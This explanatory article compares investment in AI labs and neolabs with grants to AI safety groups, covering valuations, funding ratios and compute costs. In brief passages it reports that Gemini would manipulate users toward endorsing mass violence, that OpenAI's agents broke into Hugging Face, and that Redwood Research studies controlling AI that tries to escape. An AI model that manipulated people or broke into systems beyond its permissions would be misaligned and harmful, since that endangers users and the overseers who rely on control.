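# Why AI labs with famous founders raise far more money than AI safety organisations

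## Who pays for AI labs and for AI safety research?

Investors fund artificial intelligence (AI) research by buying shares in the companies that build AI models. Chip makers and cloud companies contribute cash or computing power, philanthropists make grants, and governments spend public money. AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, draws on the same sources in very different proportions. Some new companies led by well-known researchers have raised a billion dollars or more before they had anything to sell. Independent safety research groups rely mostly on grants, which range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

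### The organisations

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the best known, makes ChatGPT. It trains models on very large numbers of specialised chips, sells access to the models, and raises more money to train the next ones.

Their success encouraged imitators. A neolab is a recent, privately funded AI research company that raises large sums before it has much revenue, if any. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) uses the name for a new generation of labs following the established three. Ineffable Intelligence in London is typical. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind and wants to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human data. The company had no product, revenue or public roadmap when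 investors put in their first large sum in the spring of 2026 (The Next Web, *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*).

The number of neolabs depends a good deal on who is counting, because there is no agreed definition of the category. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 that had raised money from investors since 2024, in a study that appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

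Independent safety organisations are groups outside the frontier labs that work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI, and most are nonprofits. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether Google's Gemini model would talk people into extreme views. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google and its users benefited from FAR.AI's test, but donors are paying for the next ones. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, has since given FAR.AI $500,000 to develop further tests for the European Union's AI Office.

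The line between labs and safety groups is less clean than these definitions suggest, because some companies describe themselves as safety-focused. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety company and is also one of the largest sellers of AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with, in the company's words, "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. SSI sells shares and intends to build the thing whose risks it worries about, so it is a neolab and not an independent safety organisation. Some of its money presumably pays for safety research all the same. How much, outsiders cannot tell: Radical Ventures, a venture firm, observed that SSI reached a valuation of $32 billion without publishing a roadmap. There are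 smaller hybrids as well. Conjecture, which Singh describes as an alignment research startup, works on designs that limit what an AI system can do and keep its reasoning understandable to people. (Alignment means making a system's actions consistent with human goals and intentions.)

### What each payer expects in return

An investor who buys newly issued shares gets a fraction of the company and no promise of repayment. The investor profits only by selling the shares later for more than they cost, to another investor, to a company that buys the whole business, or to the public after a stock market listing. Venture capital funds, which specialise in young companies, expect many of their investments to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, predicted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue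 & eager investors* that the "vast majority" of neolabs would never cross the technical gap they face. An investor who agrees with Garg might still buy shares in them, because one company the size of OpenAI would cover many losses.

Some investors may not need the company to succeed. A Forbes article, which appears in Chinese on 虎嗅网 as *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), described investors who will pay a very high price partly because they can resell the shares while demand stays high.

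Chip makers and cloud companies want customers as well as a return on their shares. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, plus a good deal of non-financial value. The study found that the cloud companies kept rights to equity and a share of revenue, and gained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Tech Monitor, reporting on the study, adds that the AI developers had to commit a large part of the investment to the investor's own cloud services, and that they received computing at a discount. Some of the money therefore returns to the investor as sales. This helps explain why, according to Forbes, technology companies care less than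 other investors about the price they pay for shares, because the investment often comes with a deal over chips or cloud services. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so they compete with the labs they invest in and supply.

Philanthropic funders receive no shares in return for a grant. They expect the recipient to do the work described in its application, and if the work goes well, the public is supposed to benefit. In 2026, for instance, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for research on trustworthy AI, with one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. The usual argument for such grants is that nobody else will fund the work. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American grantmaker, argues that a company which makes AI more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant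 and fall on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. A grantmaker has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it, and economists make the same one about pollution.

Governments pay for safety work because they want to know what a model can do before the public gets it. The British and American institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, while the EU's AI Office gained binding enforcement powers in August 2026. Founders Pledge argues that all of these bodies are small and need outside experts to carry out even their basic duties, which should make them natural customers for independent safety organisations. Governments also put money into AI labs. The UK government's Sovereign AI Fund, for example, was one of the investors in Ineffable Intelligence (Quartz, 2026).

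Finally, frontier labs employ safety researchers, whom they pay out of revenue and investors' money. The labs expect this research to help them build models that they can release and that customers will trust. This spending is easy to overlook because it appears in no list of grants and the labs seldom publish it. Yet Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* states that the leading labs carry out most of the safety research on the largest models. It also argues that these labs often have less commercial incentive to pursue basic safety science than to improve their products.

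Labs sometimes fund outside safety researchers too. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has had more than $10 million for grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists as supporters of the fund. Adding together the labs' safety spending, the philanthropists' grants and the fund's grants would therefore count some money twice.

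Outside the labs, a few payers matter most for safety research:

- Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015, chiefly with the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names a single funder for its round, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to whom a panel of evaluators recommends grants.
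- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic and nonprofit researchers.
- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ staff to test models for dangerous abilities.

### Track record, contacts and fame

An investor in a neolab usually has no sales figures to check, so the founder's name matters much more than it would for a company with ten thousand customers. Leonis Capital compares the pricing of these companies to an auction of people, in which the price depends on who founded the company, who is willing to join and who will vouch for it, and investors' eagerness in one round can raise the price in the next. A famous founder here means one whose name is known well beyond their colleagues and whom investors or the press give as a reason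 for the funding. Such a founder normally has three different assets, all of which people tend to call "reputation".

One thing investors pay for is a founder's track record. Silver, for example, led the teams behind the celebrated game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar. Such a record is evidence, though imperfect, that someone who solved one hard problem can solve another.

A founder who isn't famous can still have contacts, people who will invest, join or make an introduction. Ben Spector was a little-known 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford when he approached venture firms with no product and no conventional slide presentation. Mint reports that his lab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was an adviser, and Jeff Dean, then chief scientist at Google DeepMind, had invested his own money. Spector's own fame is very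 unlikely to explain the funding, but contacts weren't his only advantage, since he also had a strong academic background and a new idea about how to train models.

Fame is how many people know someone's name, including people who could not judge their work. It can attract reporters, job applicants and investors afraid of missing out. Many researchers with an excellent record are not famous, and some famous researchers don't have an excellent record.

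Silver has all three assets, so his case is hard to interpret. An investor who heard one of his pitches told Forbes that he rambled for half an hour without slides or a written memo and left the firm with more questions than answers. That firm was not persuaded, but others invested $1.1 billion. His fame may explain their decision, but an investor who knew what he had done at DeepMind could also reasonably forgive a bad presentation. Later evidence can separate these explanations only if one asset varies while the others stay fixed, for example when evaluators see the same work under a known and an unknown name, or when people with similar achievements have very different publicity.

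The reason funders back famous founders matters to a safety group that is short of money. If funders are paying for a track record, better results would help the group raise more. If they are paying for contacts, a few introductions may help it more than another paper. If they are paying for fame itself, they are giving some of the money to the wrong people.

### Valuation, pledge and cash

News reports about AI funding mix different kinds of figure, including valuations and money raised. A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from the price of the shares it has just sold. If a company sells $1 billion of new shares at a valuation of $10 billion, counting the new money, it receives $1 billion and the investor owns 10% of the company. The other $9 billion is the value of everyone else's shares at the same price, and the company does not have that money to spend on chips. Adding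 the two figures to get "$11 billion of funding" would wrongly treat the $9 billion as funding and count the $1 billion twice.

It also matters whether a valuation is "post-money", which includes the new cash, or "pre-money", which leaves it out:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new cash

investor's share = new cash ÷ post-money valuation

If the $10 billion had been a pre-money figure, the same $1 billion would have bought only 9.1% of the company. Journalists do not always say which figure they are using. Ineffable Intelligence raised its $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion post-money, according to its law firm in Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). (Seed financing is a company's first sizeable sale of shares to investors.) Advanced Machine Intelligence, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's new company, raised $1.03 billion at $3.5 billion pre-money,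 according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Comparing those two valuations directly makes Ineffable look 46% more valuable. LeCun's company is worth $4.53 billion post-money, so the difference is actually about 13%.

Even a correct post-money valuation can be misleading. Forbes found from company filings that Ineffable Intelligence sold its seed shares in two batches. Sequoia Capital and others first put in $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million, for roughly a sixth of the company. About a month later, investors including Sequoia put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, for a little over a fifth. The $5.1 billion valuation reported in headlines applies the second price to every share, including those sold for a tiny fraction of that price a few weeks earlier.

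Valuations are useful for showing what the latest buyers thought a share was worth, but adding them together does not give the total funding labs have received. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined private valuation of AI research labs at about $1.68 trillion. Investors have given the labs far less than that.

A philanthropic pledge is a public promise of money that the donor may pay later, in part or not at all, so the amount pledged can differ from the amount given. Tuna and Moskovitz have pledged to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. By November 2025 they had given away over $4 billion with Coefficient Giving's help, across all causes, from malaria to farm animals. Small grants can also include money that is only pledged. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Palisade Research* records $1.1 million from Tallinn to Palisade Research,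 a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Only $10,000 of this was given outright. The rest was a matching pledge of $1,123,000, which pays out only as other donors give.

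## How large is the funding gap?

In 2025, investors put a little over $500 into American AI companies for every dollar that philanthropists granted for AI safety. Including the frontier labs' safety staff lowers the ratio to roughly 310 to 1. If all the money Anthropic raised is also counted as safety funding, because Anthropic calls itself a safety company, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. People who quote very different figures for the gap may therefore differ only in what they count as safety funding.

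### Investment in AI companies

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, about 2.6 times the 2024 figure, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *Venture Monitor* (2026), produced by the financial data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, gives a lower figure of $222.1 billion for the same country and year.

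Most of the $64 billion difference probably comes from what Stanford and PitchBook count. Stanford uses data from the data company Quid, which includes venture capital, private equity and other private financing for any AI company that has received more than $1.5 million since 2013. PitchBook counts equity investments in US-based startups, whether the investor is a wealthy individual or a large corporation, and excludes debt-only deals. Quid and PitchBook also each use their own definition of an AI company, so no simple adjustment converts one figure into the other.

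PitchBook's count of American venture funding has changed between publications. Its January edition put all 2025 deals at $339.4 billion, with 65.4% of the money going to AI. A later yearbook from NVCA (2026) gives $320 billion and the same AI share, which would lower the AI total from about $222 billion to about $209 billion. The difference hardly matters here, because funding for AI safety organisations is hundreds of times smaller than either total.

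More seriously, both totals include companies that aren't AI labs, such as those that sell coding assistants, build software for robots or recruit experts to help train other companies' models. Counting only the two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives at least $68 billion. Stanford HAI lists $40 billion for OpenAI in March 2025 and $13 billion for Anthropic in September, and PitchBook-NVCA lists another $15 billion for Anthropic in the last quarter. But the broad totals also leave out whatever Google spends on Google DeepMind from its own revenue, because they count only private investment, so they miss almost all the funding of one of the three leading frontier labs.

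The money is also concentrated in very few deals. PitchBook-NVCA report that half of all American venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of deals, or about eight of an estimated 16,700. The average AI deal was worth $56.9 million, but the median was $5.9 million, and several independent safety organisations have received more than the median. An ordinary AI startup is therefore not obviously richer than an established safety group, and the enormous gap is between safety groups and a few dozen companies at the top.

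Public money does little to narrow the gap. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on contracts and grants for all kinds of AI from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year.

Venture funding grew further in 2026. American venture deals in all sectors totalled $267.2 billion in the first quarter, more than double the previous quarterly record, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). Under30CEO's *VC Funding Hits a Record $510B as AI Swallows the Market* (2026) reports that startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of the year, of which OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion. Under30CEO is a business advice site that does not name its data provider, so its figures are less trustworthy than PitchBook's, but they fit the same trend.

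### Grants for AI safety

Nobody keeps official accounts of AI safety funding, so the total has to be added up from the funders' own published figures. The sums below cover only AI safety, as far as anyone can separate it from a funder's other causes.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
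| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Smaller funds | about $20 million | about $25 million |
| **Total** | **about $555 million** | **about $1.8 billion** |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises large donors, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Lightcone Commons is a new fund whose first backers include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Smaller funds such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund support individuals and new projects.

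The 2025 total could easily be wrong by a third, nearly all because the figure for Coefficient Giving is uncertain. That figure comes from 226 public grants by two of Coefficient's funds, one for advanced AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. It may be too high because some of the money may have gone to other dangers, such as pandemics. It would also leave out any grants that Coefficient does not publish, which would make it too low.

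Total giving by Cari Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, offers a rough check on the $400 million. They gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 across all causes, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. If the $400 million had all been their money and they had paid it all that year, AI would have taken up to two thirds of their giving. That is possible but seems high, since global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. Other donors now give through Coefficient too, and a grant announced in one year may be paid over several. If only half of the $400 million should count as AI safety funding for 2025, the field's total falls to $355 million and investors outspent it by about 800 to 1.

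The projections for 2026 are less reliable than the 2025 figures. Longview's running total of money directed to AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, and the $350 million projection assumes it will direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety, which is part of a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

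If the projections hold, safety grants will have more than tripled in a year, which is very fast for any branch of philanthropy. But OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly raised $217 billion in six months, about 120 times what safety funders expect to give in the whole year.

The table excludes some public and company money. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund called the Alignment Project, which in February 2026 had just over £27 million (around $35 million) for about 60 projects in eight countries. Of this, £5.6 million came from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the fund is one of the largest dedicated to independent AI safety research, and a typical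 project gets between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing as well. PitchBook's average AI deal is more than $20 million larger than the entire fund.

Almost all of this money is American or British. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a ChinaTalk article by a former Beijing resident, says that independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money". The country has hundreds of billionaires, but its charities must by law register, disclose their accounts, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Safety work there therefore depends mostly on the state. By contrast, private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, by Quid's count, which excludes the state's own investment funds.

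### Safety staff inside the labs

The frontier labs do not publish how many of their staff work on safety. In early 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for the number. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for staff doing safety-related work.

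Glass.ai identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

The method overcounts safety staff in some ways and undercounts them in others. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounty schemes, who are paid for reporting faults and often are not employees. It also defined safety broadly, from alignment and security to preventing chatbots from reinforcing users' psychosis. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who has no profile or describes the job in other words.

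OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection to the method is reasonable, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may well work in a product team and never use the word "safety" on LinkedIn. It would be stronger if any of the companies had offered a better number, but none did. If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, the share would be about 10%, well above 3.4% but still a small minority.

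Headcount is also a poor measure of spending. Safety research on large models needs a lot of computing power, and ten people with thousands of chips can cost more than a hundred people without them. Promises of computing power can be unreliable measures too. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year the team had dissolved and both leaders had left. An estimate of OpenAI's safety budget based on that promise would have been very large and probably wrong.

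No lab has published the cost of a safety researcher, so any dollar estimate rests on an assumption. At $1 million per person each year for pay, overheads and some computing, the 373 people would cost $373 million. At $3 million per person, which allows for much more computing, they would cost $1.1 billion, twice the total of all outside grants in 2025. The labs may already be the largest funders of AI safety work, but outsiders can't confirm it.

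### One gap, three ratios

The calculation divides private investment in American AI companies by safety funding, both for 2025. The table counts $1 million for each member of the labs' safety staff. Among companies that call themselves safety-focused, it includes only Anthropic, counting the $28 billion from the two rounds above. It leaves Anthropic's 119 safety staff out of the staff total to avoid counting them twice.

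| What counts as safety money | Amount | Against $285.9 billion (Stanford HAI) | Against $222.1 billion (PitchBook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grants | $0.56 billion | 515 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| Grants and the labs' safety staff | $0.93 billion | 310 to 1 | 240 to 1 |
| Grants, safety staff and all of Anthropic's new money | $28.8 billion | 10 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The size of the gap depends more on what counts as safety money than on the data source or the assumed cost of staff. Changing the definition of safety money changes the ratio about fiftyfold, while using PitchBook's figures instead of Stanford HAI's changes each ratio by less than a quarter. Assuming that staff cost $3 million per person lowers the ratio with lab staff included from 310 to 1 to about 170 to 1.

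Outside grants are the right measure for claims about independent scrutiny, which depends on people who can test a model and publish an embarrassing result without losing their jobs. The total should therefore exclude spending on the labs' own staff, however good their work is. A few of the grants include lab money, so the fully independent total is slightly lower.

The ratio that includes lab staff is the best of the three for claims about how much effort goes into making AI safe, though it is also the least certain. A technique that stops a model from deceiving its users is just as useful if OpenAI paid its inventor. The ratio is slightly lopsided because it counts Google DeepMind's safety staff on one side but leaves out Google's spending on DeepMind on the other.

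Anthropic's total funding is a bad measure of spending on safety because, by Glass.ai's count, most of its staff do other work. The total better supports a much narrower claim, that investors will fund a company that promises to be careful. Supporters of the company might reply that a careful lab at the frontier makes AI safer because it can set standards that others follow. Perhaps it does, but that influence wouldn't make the money it spends on data centres safety spending. Including Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence would lower the ratio further and raise the same problem.

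All three ratios compare money coming in, but a lab may spend a funding round over several years, as a nonprofit may with a large grant. Labs also spend much of their money on chips, which a policy research group hardly needs. A ratio of 500 to 1 therefore does not mean that safety organisations need 500 times as much money.

### The case that safety groups are already rich

Some critics think the same donors give too much. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology and culture, has spent years tracing who funds organisations that warn of existential risk from AI, the danger that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. By late 2025 she had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Fortune (2025) names Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik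 Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt mapped a much larger sum, about $2.9 billion in funding for organisations concerned with existential risk. About 71% of it, or roughly $2.1 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving.

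The $2.9 billion combines grants that funders have already paid with projections that stretch over many years, so it is not a yearly budget. Many of the groups she follows also campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, which is different work from testing models. It is fairer to compare her total with many years of investment. Stanford HAI put private investment in American AI companies since 2013 at $757.3 billion, about 260 times as much. Even if safety groups had spent the whole $2.9 billion in 2025, investors would have put in nearly $100 for every dollar the groups spent.

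Weiss-Blatt's map adds little evidence about the size of the funding gap. She makes a good point, though, that the safety field depends on very few people, and the map is better evidence for that. The grants for 2025 give almost the same result, with Coefficient supplying about 72% of the total. The two counts draw on some of the same public grants, so neither independently confirms the other, but it would take a very large error in either to make Coefficient a minor funder. A safety group that loses Coefficient's support has few other funders to approach, whereas a startup turned down by one venture fund can try dozens of others.

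Weiss-Blatt is also right that $2.9 billion can pay for a great deal of persuasion, which is far cheaper than training a frontier model. A group with a few million dollars can hire lobbyists, brief journalists and train campaigners. It is fair to ask whether safety groups have too much political influence, but answering that requires comparing their spending with what AI companies spend on lobbying and elections, not on chips.

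Totals like these are easily inflated. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, and the New York Post repeated the figures in an article about AI "doomerism". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* rightly calls the Post's account deceptive. The $5.9 billion supposedly spent on AI is far more than the roughly $4 billion that Tuna and Moskovitz had given to all causes by late 2025. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for donations to politicians, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

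### What individual organisations have

It is hard to tell from field-wide totals what any one group can afford. Published funding figures for independent safety organisations are also hard to compare, because some groups announce a grant, others add up pledges from several funders, and few say how long the money must last.

| Organisation | Latest reported sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Raised from Coefficient Giving in 2026 |
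| Redwood Research | $36 million | A grant from Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Commitments made by several funders during 2025 |
| Palisade Research | $1.1 million | A grant from Jaan Tallinn, nearly all of it conditional on matching donations |

Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant. So for an outside view of a serious accident, OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the world, relied on a nonprofit whose money comes largely from a single philanthropic funder.

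FAR.AI, the group that tested whether Gemini would manipulate people, has a broader range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the frontier labs help fund. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. By comparison, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in its 2025 seed round, more than sixty times FAR.AI's commitments for the year.

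Resolution is a very recent exception among the safety groups. It wants to combine deep theory with AI systems that carry out alignment research themselves, and it argues that this takes a big organisation with a lot of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it raised its $160 million within a couple of months of starting, merged with another safety group called Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. The $160 million is slightly more than all the funders other than Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025. Resolution was also looking for a co-founder to raise ten times as much in its next round. That would be $1.6 billion, nearly as much as safety funders expect to give in total in 2026.

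## Why do AI labs attract more money than safety groups?

AI labs would raise much more money than safety groups even if nobody in AI were famous. Labs can sell what they make, and a small chance of an enormous profit can justify a very high share price. Labs also need far more computing power than most safety groups, and safety groups may struggle to find enough people to use more money well. Expected profit is probably the most important of these causes, because without it nobody would pay for a lab's computing power.

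### Who keeps the gain

A company that trains a better model can charge for it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, a report on the filing Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with it. Customers who stop paying lose access, so Anthropic can keep a good part of the value it creates.

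When a safety group publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, every lab and government can use it without paying. People who use the safer models can benefit without ever hearing of the group. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can practically exclude those who haven't paid. National defence is the standard example, and published research comes close.

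Public goods attract too little money because each person who benefits compares the whole cost with only their own share of the benefit. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour would cost $2 million to develop and would save each of ten labs $500,000. The test would be well worth developing, since the labs would save $5 million in total, but no single lab would spend $2 million to save $500,000. If they split the cost, each would pay $200,000 and end up $300,000 better off. But any one lab would gain more by refusing to pay and using the published test for free. If the test also protects millions of people who buy nothing from these labs, the shortfall is worse, because those people are even harder to organise. Governments avoid this problem for defence by taxing everyone.

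In the same way, if two funders both want a group to survive, each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, objects to donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort", giving only when a group or its most important project would otherwise be in trouble. He argues that they reward organisations for putting their best work in danger and punish those that protect it.

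Labs have a version of this problem too, since their discoveries can reach competitors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, points out that a rival that learns what worked at a frontier lab could get the same results for a fraction of the cost. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping their methods secret and selling access to a model rather than the model itself. A safety nonprofit could also keep its methods secret, but then it would protect far fewer people.

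### A small chance of a very large return

Suppose investors pay $1 billion for 10% of a new lab, which puts its valuation at $10 billion. If the lab is one day worth $1 trillion, their shares will be worth $100 billion. If it fails, they will get nothing. On average they break even if the chance of success is 1%:

1% × 10% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Investors break even on average if a company's chance of success equals its post-money valuation divided by what it would be worth if it succeeded. Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5.1 billion, would need about a 0.5% chance of reaching $1 trillion. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion, would need a 3.2% chance.

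A trillion dollars is no longer an absurd figure to use when valuing an AI lab. In October 2026, reports put Anthropic's likely value at its planned stock market listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, five years after it was founded. If each of the 119 neolabs that Leonis Capital counted had a 1% chance of reaching $1 trillion, about one of them would get there on average. The investor Ashu Garg, who expects most neolabs to fail, told Mint that a lab only incrementally better than the alternatives won't matter. If he is right, the price of a neolab depends almost entirely on a small chance that it becomes extremely valuable.

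The simple calculation leaves out dilution and delay. An investor's share is diluted, or shrinks, when a company sells new shares to other people. If the lab sells 20% of itself in each of three later rounds, the first investors' 10% falls to about 5.1%. If success also takes seven years and these investors want an average return of 20% a year, the chance of success they need to break even rises from 1% to about 7%. A decent chance of selling the company for a few billion dollars would lower that figure.

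Nobody can measure whether a company without a product has a 1% chance of success. One investor might estimate 1% and another 0.1%, and no evidence available at the time would show who was right, though the first should pay ten times as much as the second. Luck also matters, because a fund that made 100 separate bets at exactly 1% would still have a 37% chance of finding no winner. At $1 billion each, those bets would cost $100 billion.

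Investors can reduce this risk by sharing the largest funding rounds. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for his new lab, Discovery Loop, in December 2026. According to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, the investors included five venture firms, Google's parent company Alphabet and more than 200 individuals.

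A grantmaker can copy only part of this reasoning. A $1 million grant with a 1% chance of preventing $1 billion of harm is worth $10 million to the public on average, so an ambitious funder should probably make it. But the funder will be $1 million poorer even if the research succeeds, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell and preventing harm earns the funder no money. A venture fund can recover its losses from one huge winner and invest again, whereas a grantmaker whose hundredth grant prevents a catastrophe still has to find the money for the next one. This means a funder can't justify a $1 billion grant to a nonprofit by its expected financial return.

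### The cost of computing

AI labs need large sums to pay for computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports. At that rate, about $49 million a day, all the outside grants for AI safety in 2025 would have covered eleven days of Anthropic's spending. OpenAI has committed to spending even more, about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times its 2025 budget.

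Training the finished model accounts for a small share of a lab's research costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and artificial training data. According to Epoch AI, most of the labs' computing money goes on experiments partly because an idea that improves a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at larger sizes, where each attempt costs more.

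Most safety work is much cheaper than the work AI labs do. A theorist needs a salary and a modest computer, and a policy group mainly needs staff. An evaluation group usually tests a model that someone else has already trained, so it pays for running the model but not for building it. Research that involves training large models or studying their internal workings costs more, which is partly why Resolution raised so much.

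Discovery Loop's founding team had 43 people when it announced its $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per person. FAR.AI's $30 million comes to about $1 million for each researcher it plans to have within a year. Even very generous salaries would not explain most of that difference, but a plan to buy computing power would.

High costs explain why an AI lab asks for billions, but investors also need a reason to provide the money, and a lab can offer them shares. A safety nonprofit could not offer shares to fund a $5 billion experiment, however brilliant the design.

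Anthropic's accounts further complicate the cost argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. This suggests customers, rather than investors, have covered most of its spending so far.

Anthropic still has a use for its cash. It has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $269 billion or more over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing. That is about twice the cash it holds. Its total commitments are larger, but estimates vary. Hindustan Times cites $417 billion in agreements made since the end of 2025, while Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

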